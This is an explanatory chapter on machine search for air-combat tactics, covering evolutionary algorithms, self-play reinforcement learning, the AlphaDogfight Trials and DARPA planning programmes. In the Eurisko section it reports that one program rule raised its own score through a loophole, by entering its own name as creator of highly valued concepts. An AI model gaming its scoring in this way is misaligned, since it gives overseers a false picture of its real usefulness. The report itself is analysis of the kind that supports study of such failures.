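*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes a long-running project that used this method to find manoeuvres for the X-31. This experimental fighter could stay under control at angles to the airflow where the wings of an ordinary fighter stall. Only two X-31s were flying, so few pilots could learn by practice how to fight in one, just as few can now learn by practice how to fight in a human-machine team.

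The simulation put one X-31 against one conventional fighter at close range. In the first version, only the X-31 learned, while its opponent followed a fixed strategy. The system found manoeuvres that exploited flight beyond the stall, and fighter test pilots judged the results favourably. The researchers argued that such a system avoided the bias of a pilot's earlier experience and did not have to run in real time.

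They also asked why a fairly primitive classifier system had worked on air combat when others often struggled with simple problems. They attributed this to how they had assigned credit to rules and encoded actions, and possibly most of all to their goal. They wanted new tactics for people to look at and did not need a system that could control an aircraft in flight. Their goal was easier to meet because a controller has to cope with every situation it encounters, while a search for ideas succeeds if one fight in a thousand contains something a pilot wants to learn.

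The test pilots' one objection was that the opponent never changed its strategy, so Smith and colleagues let both aircraft learn. Both developed strategies that the researchers call "objectively interesting", but the results became harder to evaluate because each aircraft's performance depended on an opponent that was also changing, a problem known as the red queen effect.

For example, suppose the X-31 wins half its fights in generation 10 and half in generation 100. This could mean that neither side has improved or that both have improved a lot. Researchers can check by matching the X-31 from generation 100 against the opponent from generation 10. If the X-31 wins 80 of 100 fights, its tactics have improved, though perhaps only against opponents from this experiment.

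The pilots' approval is good evidence that the manoeuvres made sense to people who fly fighters, but weaker evidence that they would work in the air, since the fights took place in a simulator. The claim of novelty also needs some care, because people had already flown one striking use of the X-31's abilities before the team published its main results. According to the history page *29 Apr 1993*, an X-31 made the first Herbst manoeuvre that day, a 180-degree turn beyond the stall with a radius of only 475 feet (145 metres). Whatever the search added must therefore lie in other manoeuvres or in when and how to use them.

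### Eurisko and the Traveller fleets

The test pilots saw the X-31 manoeuvres after the search had produced them, but in an earlier case a person took part in the selection throughout. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, tells how Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, used his program Eurisko to enter the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame he had never played. Players designed fleets of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, with some fifty design factors per ship.

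He gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, each with a numerical worth of up to 1,000. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and adjusted the numbers. The energy gun, for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to resist it. Eurisko also turned the results into rules of thumb, such as preferring smaller ships, and used them to guide later designs. Its changes were random at first and became less so, whereas the mutations in a simple genetic algorithm stay random.

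The search took about 10,000 battles of two to thirty minutes each. Even at two minutes each, that is about two weeks of continuous computing. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first battle, Lenat lost 50 of his 96 ships and his opponent lost 19 of 20.

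The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was destroyed. A designer who thinks of lifeboats as a means of escape might never have tried using one to avoid defeat.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and released the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat won again and stopped competing after the organisers told him that another win would end the tournaments.

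Commentators disagree about how much of this was the program's work. Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. Some later commentators think 40 per cent is too high, because he had an interest in promoting his software, and others doubt that it worked as he described. Lenat's own accounts also conflict. In 2009 he recalled ships with powerful weapons and no defence, though after 28 years he may have misremembered.

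Two wins in a row are unlikely to be luck, but they reflect the combined work of Lenat and Eurisko. Measuring how much each contributed would have required a second fleet that Eurisko evolved without Lenat's morning corrections.

Those corrections also mattered because a rule could score highly without being useful. Johnson reports that the worth of one of Eurisko's new rules of thumb kept rising because of a loophole in the scoring. The rule only found the most highly valued concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat caught the problem by looking at what the rule did.

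### ALPHA and the expert who could not beat it

In 2016 a system called ALPHA attracted wide attention for beating a human expert in simulated air combat. The trade magazine Design Engineering describes it as a genetic-fuzzy system for uncrewed combat aircraft. Fuzzy rules use graded categories. A target at 45 kilometres might count as 0.7 "near" and 0.3 "far", so the rules for near and far targets both contribute to the response, in those proportions. In such systems, a genetic algorithm adjusts the categories and the rules. An engineer can read each rule, but predicting what many of them will do together is harder.

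Early versions of ALPHA easily beat other programs. Gene Lee, who had trained with thousands of US Air Force pilots, then tried repeatedly to shoot down more mature versions and lost every protracted engagement. He was surprised by "how aware and reactive it was" and said it switched instantly between attack and defence.

This is evidence that evolved rules can fight well in a simulator, but much weaker evidence that evolution can find new tactics. Lee's comments are about timing and reactions, and a program that responds instantly could win with ordinary manoeuvres. One way to test this would be to repeat the fights with ALPHA slowed to human reaction times. If it still won, its choice of manoeuvres would explain more of its success, and people would have more reason to study its rules for tactics they could teach.

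### What the ACE0 researchers found

The Australian researchers behind the ACE0 simulator studied more directly where new behaviour comes from. Papasimeon and Benke describe five phases of evolutionary work, which gradually expanded what the algorithm could change. They began with the stern conversion, the manoeuvre for getting behind another aircraft, and evolved only its numerical settings. Many earlier projects had gone no further than this. *Tactics Exploration Framework based on Genetic Programming* notes that experts typically built the structure of a tactic and used the algorithm to tune the important numbers.

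In the second phase, the researchers kept the parts of the manoeuvre but removed the rules for moving between them and evolved new rules. In the third, they replaced the parts with basic commands. In the last two phases, they worked with behaviour trees and used genetic programming, which evolves the structure of a program as well as its numbers.

The second and third phases used finite state machines, in which an aircraft stays in one state, such as "pure pursuit", until a condition moves it to another. Each condition checked whether the other aircraft's relative position, velocity and acceleration lay within certain limits. There are three quantities with three directions each, and each direction has a lower and an upper limit, so one condition needs 18 numbers. A machine with n states, in which any state can lead to any other, needs

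18 × n × (n − 1)

numbers. The version built from the four parts of the stern conversion had 216. The version built from seven basic commands, such as flying left and up, had 756.

Both versions fought four kinds of opponent. Against an aircraft flying straight, the four-part version rediscovered the standard stern conversion without being given its settings. Against an opponent trying a stern conversion, both versions learned to wait until the opponent turned away and then follow it.

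The two versions differed most clearly against an opponent whose stern conversion had been improved by evolution. The seven-command version drew this opponent into a turn and then looped around behind it, a tactic the four-part version never found. The seven-command version also scored significantly higher against every opponent except the one that flew straight. This supports the concern that ready-made manoeuvres steer a search towards what people already know. However, the researchers also gave the seven-command version twice the population and more than three times as many generations, which may explain part of the difference.

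Papasimeon and Benke call finding a workable cost function (the score, seen as something to minimise) "a primary challenge" in all of this work. The state-machine experiments show why. Every second for 250 seconds, the aircraft earned one point for each of five conditions:

- The target was within 30 degrees of its nose.
- It was within 30 degrees of the target's tail.
- The range was between 500 and 3,000 feet.
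- The difference in height was under 500 feet.
- The difference in speed was under 100 knots.

An aircraft that met three of the five conditions throughout would score 750 without ever being in position to fire, while one that met none for 110 seconds and all five for the remaining 140 would score 700.

The score produced valid solutions, but it worked against the stern conversion, which begins with a turn away from the target. That turn loses points at first, and a half-evolved conversion may turn away and never come back. Pointing at the target earns points at once and needs no changes of state. The four-part version often settled within 20 generations, in many cases on a mediocre solution such as pointing at the target. A longer search can help, and some algorithms reward candidates for being different as well as successful.

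### Readable rules and what they cost

Evolutionary search is attractive for tactics mainly because people can choose a readable encoding. The three-number decoy rule is close to something an instructor could brief. The ACE0 researchers considered their state machines more readable than the X-31 rules for the same reason.

But readability depends on the size of the encoding as well as its form. The seven-command machine found the most original tactic but was the harder encoding to read. It has 42 possible transitions with 18 limits each, and no pilot would learn a manoeuvre from that list. When several transitions were allowed at once, the machine chose between them at random, so the same situation could lead to different actions. People would still have to watch the replays and work out a simpler rule.

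It also took more computing to search. With 100 candidates, 1,000 generations and five fights per candidate, one full run takes 500,000 fights, or almost four years of simulated flight if each lasts 250 seconds. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI needed up to 44 hours of computing to learn suitable behaviours in a military simulator called the Next Generation Threat System, which simulated 92 days of flight in that time, about 50 times faster than real time. At the same speed, one full ACE0 run would take about a month, and the ACE0 researchers repeated each experiment 30 times. FFI concluded that it needed a simpler and faster simulator for machine learning. Running fights in parallel also shortens the wait, since the candidates in a generation do not depend on one another.

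Lam, Masek and colleagues (2019) found in *A simheuristic approach for evolving agent behaviour* that success depends on tuning several of the algorithm's own settings, including the mutation rate. In the ACE0 experiments, each number in the four-part version had a 10 per cent chance of changing, which alters about 22 of the 216 numbers. The same rate would alter about 76 numbers in the seven-command version and could easily break a good candidate, so the researchers cut it to 0.1 per cent, or less than one change per candidate on average.

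Mixed teams make the encoding longer still, because each type of vehicle may need its own rules. Wilson, King and Peterson note in *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams* that most research on groups of agents has used identical members, although different members may complement one another and so do some tasks more efficiently. The X-31 and ACE0 state-machine experiments had one aircraft on each side. Some of the ACE0 researchers later evolved behaviour trees for a whole team of software agents in a wargame.

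These combat studies date from the 1980s to the early 2020s and do not show that any air force relies on evolutionary search in 2026. The method is still used elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. The proposed changes are informed guesses, much like Eurisko's later designs. AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can check the answer, and for a combat tactic that check would still be a simulated fight.

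## Search by trial and error: reinforcement learning and self-play

An evolutionary search usually judges a tactic by its score over whole fights, while reinforcement learning also uses what happens during each fight. The agent tries an action, observes what follows, and becomes slightly more or less likely to repeat that action in a similar situation. Over millions of fights, these small changes can turn random flying into skilled air combat. However, the resulting policy may win without containing any tactic that a person can write down.

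### How a policy learns from its own fights

The aim is still to raise J, the expected total score. The policy is now a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, written θ. Policy-gradient methods play many fights and use them to estimate how to change θ:

∇J(θ) ≈ average over fights of Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ)

∇ is the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ after observing oₜ. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better the fight went after that action than it usually does under this policy from the same situation. Training makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

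Suppose the left aircraft in the example team is 50 kilometres from the enemy and is equally likely to turn away or fly on. Turning away leads to 6 points on average and flying on leads to 4, so the overall average is 5. If the aircraft turns, the advantage (the difference from that average) is +1, and the algorithm makes turning more likely. If it flies on, the advantage is −1, and the algorithm makes flying on less likely, which also raises the chance of turning. If the algorithm adjusts a single number, converts it to a probability with the common logistic formula and uses a step size of 0.1, one fight raises the chance of turning from 50 to about 51.2 per cent.

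Real results are noisier, because a missile may miss even after a well-timed turn. Algorithms therefore average over many fights and keep each change small. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that removes the incentive for large changes. With the paper's settings, if the policy chose an action 30 per cent of the time, raising that figure above 36 per cent in one update brings no further benefit.

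The advantage depends on a forecast of how well the policy usually does. One network, the critic, learns to make this forecast, and a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent always fights its latest version. This can fail when no tactic beats all the others. Suppose each side can attack directly, use a decoy or hold back. The decoy draws direct attackers out of position. A team that holds back ignores the decoy and keeps its missiles, but a direct attack catches that team before it is ready. The invented figures below show how often the tactic in each row beats the tactic in each column.

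| | Direct attack | Decoy | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Decoy | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Hold back | 20% | 80% | 50% |

If the agent starts with the direct attack, the best reply is the decoy. The best reply to the decoy is to hold back, and the best reply to holding back is the direct attack. Each version beats the one before it in four fights out of five, so a graph of those results would show steady progress, even though the fourth version is the same as the first.

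Engineers can avoid this cycle by keeping the old versions and training the agent against all of them. Each of the three tactics wins half its fights against an equal mix of the three, so the agent gains nothing by switching among them. If a fourth tactic won 60 per cent of its fights against each of the others, an agent that faced only the direct attack would still choose the decoy, which wins 80 per cent. Against the equal mix, the agent would choose the fourth tactic, because it wins 60 per cent of its fights and the decoy wins 50.

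If there is no such fourth tactic, the safest choice is to pick among the three at random. An opponent who has studied the team can then win no more than half the fights, compared with 80 per cent against a team that always used the same tactic. The squadron should therefore receive all three tactics and advice to vary them, because a report that named only the latest winner would mislead it.

A population helps only if its members differ, and copies saved from one training run may be too alike.

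### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known test of such agents against a person took place in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had invited eight teams to train software to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the organisers' side. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents, which ranged from an aircraft that flew straight and level to a trained agent. After preliminary rounds, the eight teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents and then one another, and the champion fought a human F-16 pilot.

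Each fight was one against one, with guns only. Nobody had to pull a trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at range d, in feet, as

(3000 − d) / 2500

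This comes to 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. The rule rewards getting close with the nose on the target, regardless of the direction of approach.

Several developers trained their agents against populations of opponents. The laboratory stored earlier versions of its agent, matched each new version against them, and added the new version to the store once it won often enough. The laboratory chose stronger opponents more often, using the Elo rating system from chess. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot show a cycle like the one in the table, where all three tactics would have the same rating.

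Heron Systems, the small company that won, trained its agent for about five weeks against a league of 102 others, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. These differed in their scores, their networks and the way they controlled the aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which came second, used thirty opponents as well as self-play. The need for variety was clear from the early rounds. The F-16 pilot Justin Mock recalls in The Daily Beast's *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA’s Simulated Drone Dogfights* that the better agents handled familiar opponents well but struggled with any that "did something even just a little different".

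Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won 5–0 against a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. He could adapt between fights, while the rules barred the agent from learning during the event. In the last fight he descended towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often crashed, but Heron had since corrected that weakness through training.

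Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result did not depend on Heron's software alone. But five fights are a small sample, and by the usual 95 per cent standard, winning all five rules out only a true win rate below about 55 per cent.

The conditions also favoured the software. The agents received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft without sensor errors. The organisers designed Banger's virtual-reality display to give him matching information, but he had to read it while flying. He felt none of the forces of hard turns, which would have told him something about his aircraft but also tired him. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other agents, notes that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a familiar setting.

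### The dispute over head-on gun attacks

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, damaged it on the approach and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. US training rules forbid passes closer than 500 feet and gun attacks from the target's front quarter. According to the Center for Public Integrity, keeping a distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris.

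The simulator did not enforce these limits, and Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger accepted that the limits would not apply in real combat, but he complained that years of obeying them had left him uncomfortable with such an attack, and that the agent could exploit this.

Javorsek called the trials a success because they were meant to earn pilots' respect for the software. But in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he limited the claim to "this limited environment". The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes him as saying the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". DeMay and colleagues concluded that the top agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics,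 such as perfect state information".

Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited smooth control. His agent changed its commands about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to change theirs fifty times a second. The slower rate helped it keep its nose on the target during the head-on pass. Banger trusted the software's aim afterward and said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot against a real enemy.

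These conclusions are compatible. Heron's agent aimed better than its opponents in a simulator that made aiming unusually valuable. A squadron cannot tell from either point whether the head-on attack would work with a real radar, a real gun and debris in the air.

Lockheed's training shows how the score can produce this behaviour. Its agent switched between three policies, all rewarded for pointing at the opponent. One was also rewarded for getting behind the opponent, and it learned to do so. The other two learned to attack from every side, including head-on. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays while the engineers adjusted the scores, so human knowledge shaped these manoeuvres even though nobody scripted them.

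Lockheed's engineers also found that the same network gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. At fifty decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss, so the engineers rounded the numbers to keep the behaviour consistent. If differences this small can decide a fight, the result depends on timing and aim too precise to pass on to a pilot in a briefing.

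The head-on attack is close to being a tactic, because an instructor could state it in a sentence. But the trials produced winning agents, not a tested set of instructions that others could follow. A human crew could not copy the agent's aim, though an uncrewed aircraft with good enough sensors might. The follow-on programme moved to real aircraft, and Johns Hopkins APL describes a May 2024 flight with the Air Force secretary aboard an AI-piloted F-16.

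### Who earned the points?

Unlike in a one-against-one fight, an agent learning in a team has to work out which members' actions led to the result, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose the left aircraft lures a hostile fighter away and the right aircraft shoots it down. If only the shooter gets the points, the left aircraft learns that acting as bait brings risk and no reward. If both get the points, the left aircraft would earn the same for flying in circles while its partner shot down the fighter alone. Researchers call an agent that learns to do this a lazy agent.

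One remedy is to compare how the team does with and without a particular action. If the team wins 80 per cent of its fights when the left aircraft acts as a decoy and 55 per cent when it flies on, the decoy adds 25 percentage points to the team's win rate. Measuring this for every action would take many extra fights, so algorithms usually train a critic to estimate the difference.

Another difficulty is that all the aircraft learn at once, so an action that worked well may fail after a teammate's policy changes. A common approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of every aircraft, while each actor receives only its own aircraft's observations. After training, each aircraft flies on its own policy without the critic.

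This arrangement suits a team that may lose its data link, because no central computer has to send commands. But the aircraft may still perform poorly without the link. In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, each aircraft always has the exact position, speed and heading of its nearest opponent and nearest teammate. The example team would get some of that information over the link, and would lose it if the link failed.

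### A simulated commander and its aircraft

Selmonaj and colleagues, from a Swiss artificial intelligence institute and the Swiss defence office Armasuisse, used this approach to train whole teams. Their simulator covers close-range combat with every aircraft at the same height. One type of aircraft is faster and more agile, and carries rockets and a cannon with a range of 2 kilometres. The other has no rockets, but its cannon reaches 4.5 kilometres. All the pilots and commanders on both sides were software.

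The researchers divided the decisions between two levels. At the lower level, each aircraft has one policy for fighting and another for escaping, which set its heading and speed and determine when it shoots. At the higher level, a commander assigns each aircraft to escape, attack the nearest opponent or attack the second nearest. It updates these assignments after about ten time steps, or sooner after an important event such as the loss of an aircraft.

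This split makes the search much smaller. The agile aircraft chooses among 13 headings and nine speeds and decides whether to fire each of its two weapons, which gives 468 possible actions. A team with two agile aircraft and one of the other type has about 51 million combinations at every step, while its commander has only 27.

Distant results are also easier to learn from at the commander's level. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a success 100 steps away counts for 0.6 per cent of an immediate one. If the commander gives an order every ten steps and the discount applies once per order, the same success counts for 60 per cent. An algorithm is therefore more likely to learn a tactic with a delayed benefit, such as a decoy that helps only later, at this level.

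The fighting policy went through five levels of training, an arrangement known as a curriculum.

| Level | Opponents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stay in one place |
| 2 | Move and fire at random |
| 3 | Follow a script: attack the nearest aircraft, sometimes flee |
| 4 | Use the policy learned at level 3 |
| 5 | Use a mixture of the policies from levels 1 to 4 |

The escape policy trained against the scripted opponents and then against the level 5 fighters. The researchers next froze all these policies and trained the commander in three-against-three fights.

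The researchers also tested how to share credit. The version that did worst gave each aircraft its own points plus half of its teammates' points. The agile aircraft earned more than before and the other type earned less, which the researchers took as a sign of lazy agents. Each aircraft did best when it received points only for its own results, so they kept that rule.

This score is a reasonable way to train good individual fighters, but it does not reward an aircraft for acting as bait to help a teammate. A search that uses this score could easily miss the decoy manoeuvre, even though the simulator allows it.

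The treatment of friendly fire is more troubling for mixed teams, where the teammate shot down could be a human pilot. An aircraft that shot down a teammate lost 2 points, the same as for being shot down itself. When the researchers also took 2 points from the victim, friendly kills fell but draws rose, because the agents became more cautious. They kept the original rule and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire could improve combat performance.

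For the escape policy, adding a reward of 0.1 points for each step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy did not make the aircraft survive longer. After 50 such steps, an aircraft had earned enough to cancel the 5-point penalty for leaving the map. When the reward also required high speed, agents flew off the map more often. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, used a smaller reward of this kind. The 2025 version uses only penalties.

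### What the win rates measure

The researchers compared 16 versions of the commander over 1,000 fights each. The best version won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. It won 53.5 per cent when it could order an attack but not choose the target. The best version with one network controlling the whole team won 60.6 per cent, close enough to 63.7 per cent that the difference may be partly luck.

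The opponents used the same fighting and escape policies, but instead of a commander they had random orders, about three-quarters of which were to fight. The 63.7 per cent therefore measures how well a team with sensible orders does against one with random orders. When the opponents always fought, the commander's side won only about half the time and lost more often than before, so part of its advantage evidently came from facing aircraft that fled at random.

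The hierarchy also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, but the ordinary version trained without the curriculum, so the advantage could have come from the commander, the curriculum or both.

The system's policies, trained in pairs, still worked in teams of five, and its commander stayed competitive when outnumbered three to five. Most fights with ten or fifteen aircraft on each side ended in draws.

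In this study, the commander's tactics are the orders it gives each aircraft. The best version of the commander ordered an attack 87 per cent of the time, usually on the nearest opponent. Selmonaj and colleagues also describe aircraft circling to get behind their opponents, which, like attacking the nearest one, would be familiar to any fighter pilot.

The researchers wrote the most readable rules in the study into the score before training began. The commander earned a small bonus for ordering an attack when an opponent was within 5 kilometres and almost straight ahead. It earned the same bonus for ordering an escape when an opponent that close was pointing at the aircraft and the aircraft was facing elsewhere. These bonuses raised the commander's win rate from 55.9 to 63.7 per cent. An instructor could brief these rules today. The search determined how the commander applies and departs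 from them, and the researchers say that the differences between their commanders are hard to explain.

### From emergent behaviour to a written tactic

Other researchers claim more directly that self-play produces tactics. A 2021 paper by Sun and colleagues has "air combat tactics emergence via self-play" in its title. Pope and colleagues write that each agent in that paper picks a basic manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn, and then adjusts how to fly it. They also cite a 2020 RAND study in which agents learned cooperative strategies for air missions in AFSIM, a US Air Force simulator.

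A behaviour is emergent if it appeared in training without anyone programming it. Such behaviour is useful evidence that a search can find coordinated behaviour, but it can be anything from a new idea to a familiar turn that the agent rediscovered. Before a squadron can use it, somebody still has to write it down as a rule and test that rule, as with the decoy manoeuvre.

Hierarchical agents make this easier because engineers can record which policy was active at each moment. Pope and colleagues plotted their agent's choices against the angle between its nose and the opponent. Engineers could use a plot like this to draft a rule, such as getting behind the opponent until the angle is small, then switching to a shooting policy.

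But the names of the policies can mislead. Selmonaj and colleagues saw aircraft flee while using the fighting policy, including when they heavily outnumbered the enemy. They regard this as a possible failure and suspect the policy had too little training in uneven fights. A pilot who had read "attack the nearest opponent" on the display would have expected the aircraft to stay.

Both hierarchies also trained in close-range combat with perfect information. The example team would start fighting beyond visual range, where radar may miss an aircraft and the pilot may not know whether the enemy has fired. Selmonaj and colleagues leave such fights to future work and are building a three-dimensional simulator with more precise aircraft dynamics.

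## Search by planning: expert-built options, faster simulators and language models

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning improve a tactic by changing it and rerunning the fight. A planning program instead starts from the current situation and searches through the moves each side could make next. Its list of possible moves must be short enough to search but still include good ones.

### Tree search and its list of moves

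A chess engine lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, building a tree of possible games. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so two moves by each side give 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of play. No computer can follow every line to the end, so the engine has to choose which ones to search.

Monte Carlo tree search chooses by playing out sample games. At each position it tries the move with the highest value of

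w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of sample games that began with the move, w is the number of those games won, and N is the number of sample games from this position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The figures below are invented and show the formula applied to the left aircraft in the example team, with c = 1.4.

| Move | Fights tried | Wins | Win rate | Value |
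|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Fly on | 35 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Climb | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.54 |

The search tries the climb next because five fights are too few to rule it out. If the climb keeps winning one fight in five, the search goes back to turning away after about ten more fights.

The search works only if it can try each move often enough to compare it with the others. If three aircraft can each choose a heading to the nearest degree, one of ten heights and one of ten speeds, they have about 5 × 10¹³ opening combinations, far too many to try each one even once. Shortening the list of options may remove the only turn that works.

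The example also differs from chess, where players take turns and see the whole board. Five aircraft act at once and each sees only part of the fight, so the program has to estimate which branch of the tree it is on.

A military force has no set list of possible moves like the one the rules of chess provide. "There is an infinite number of things I could do next," the DARPA programme manager Aaron Kofford says in Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI*. Kofford ran SCEPTER, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency, which paid three contractors to try different ways of reducing the possibilities.

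### Expert rules and drawn networks in SCEPTER

Charles River Analytics, a research firm, combined expert rules with learning. Its scientist Michael Harradon points out that a driver at a junction chooses between left, right and straight on rather than weighing every angle from 0 to 180 degrees. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that work in a similar way. A small specialised language defines a set of meaningful observations and actions, and a neural network learns how to use them. For the example team, the language might include "draw the nearest fighter away" and "climb to attack height", and the network would learn when to do each.

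The researchers tried this in a version of *StarCraft II* with added sea and undersea forces. They report that the language made the set of actions much smaller and let people interpret the resulting plans. Human judgement affects the plans mainly through the choice of vocabulary. If the language has no expression for switching off a radar, the network will never propose an ambush that depends on doing so.

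Parallax Advanced Research, a non-profit organisation, asked experts to draw the options as a flowchart, which it calls a causal network. Its scientist Van Parunak illustrates this with the nursery rhyme "Little Miss Muffet". When the spider arrives, she can run away, keep eating, squash it or eat it, and each choice leads to a new situation with its own choices. The experts mark situations as good or bad, and an algorithm runs through the chart repeatedly to learn which paths lead to good ones. The algorithm does not have to interpret the story, so it runs very fast.

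A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one of Parallax's military scenarios, which has almost a thousand events. Even a small part of such a chart can hold more paths than its author could have considered. With three options at each event, there are about 3.5 billion possible paths through 20 events. The algorithm can therefore find a sequence that surprises the person who drew the chart, but that person will have thought of every step in it. Parunak says that eating the spider first occurred to him in fifth grade, and a chart drawn by someone who had never thought of it would leave it out.

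### What a simplified simulator loses

The defence company BAE Systems worked on reducing the computation needed for each simulated fight. The Pentagon already has detailed simulators that specialists have refined for decades, often with classified data on real weapons, but these need too much computing power to run millions of times. BAE uses data from such a simulator to train a simplified copy, which it calls a "tailorable abstraction". A learning algorithm then trains in the copy.

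BAE's Marco Pravia told Breaking Defense that experts have to judge which details a faster, simplified simulator can leave out. An expert might reasonably leave out the brief delay before a radar finds a turning target again. If a decoy works by turning to cause that delay, the simplified simulator will score the turn as useless.

Tactics whose win rates are overestimated are more likely to rank highest. Suppose 10,000 tactics each really win half their fights, and the faster copy of the simulator gives win rates that are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The top-ranked tactic will then appear to win about 69 per cent of its fights.

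According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, a few of the best courses of action will go through trusted high-fidelity simulators and human review. This should expose tactics that the simplified simulator scored too high. But it can't find good tactics that the simplified simulator scored too low, because nobody will run them again.

DARPA says the programme runs at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, with up to 10,000 agents. Part of this speed comes from letting only nearby forces affect one another. This suits a gunfight, but in the example it could leave out the interaction between the decoy and a teammate tens of kilometres away.

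A later call for proposals from small businesses, DARPA's *SBIR*, which closed in June 2025, asked for a mathematical version of the same shortcut. In its simplest form, a short list of summary quantities z stands for the whole battle, and a fixed matrix K moves it forward one step:

zₜ₊₁ = K zₜ, so zₙ = Kⁿ z₀

K can usually be split into patterns that each grow or shrink by a constant factor λ at every step. To find the state after 600 steps, the computer raises each λ to the power of 600 instead of calculating every step in between. This method suits gradual changes such as fuel use better than sudden ones such as a missile hit.

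The call also asked developers to separate judging plans from writing them, so that one fast model could compare plans from different systems.

Kofford called SCEPTER "a pretty crazy idea" and said that military planners would decide whether its output was useful. DARPA says the technology can discover "novel and surprising" courses of action but gives no results from contests with human planners. So far, the claims about its speed and novelty come only from DARPA.

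### DISCORD and a portfolio in place of one best tactic

DARPA opened a further programme, *DISCORD* (Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses), to proposals on 15 May 2026. DARPA describes its goal as a "tactics engine" that uses live sensor data and detailed simulation to generate tactics and adapt them as the situation changes. The programme implements Ender's Foundry, a wider Pentagon simulation project.

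The engine is meant to give commanders several good, distinct strategies instead of a single optimum. This is useful because an enemy who can work out the best tactic can prepare for it, and because which tactic ranks best depends on how they are scored. If two tactics win 80 and 78 per cent of simulated fights, the two-point gap may be smaller than the simulator's error, and a commander who sees both can choose the one that suits the crews.

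Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* adds that the outputs should be explainable and that commanders should be able to validate them. The work would have two 12-month phases. G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* names the three technical areas. Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026), which includes an automated summary of DARPA's briefing slides, describes what each area would do.

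| Technical area | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantage Engine | Generate strategies quickly, using methods for analysing irregular patterns over time |
| Human-Machine Teaming | Help people and software decide together, and faster |
| Live Adaptation Experimentation | Combine the parts and test them with real forces, people in simulators and fully simulated forces |

DARPA plans to drop some teams during the programme and end with an exercise against enemy tactics new to the system. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026) lists the research organisations IDA and MITRE as taking part in the evaluation. DARPA's programme page lists no contractors or results, so all of this is still a stated aim.

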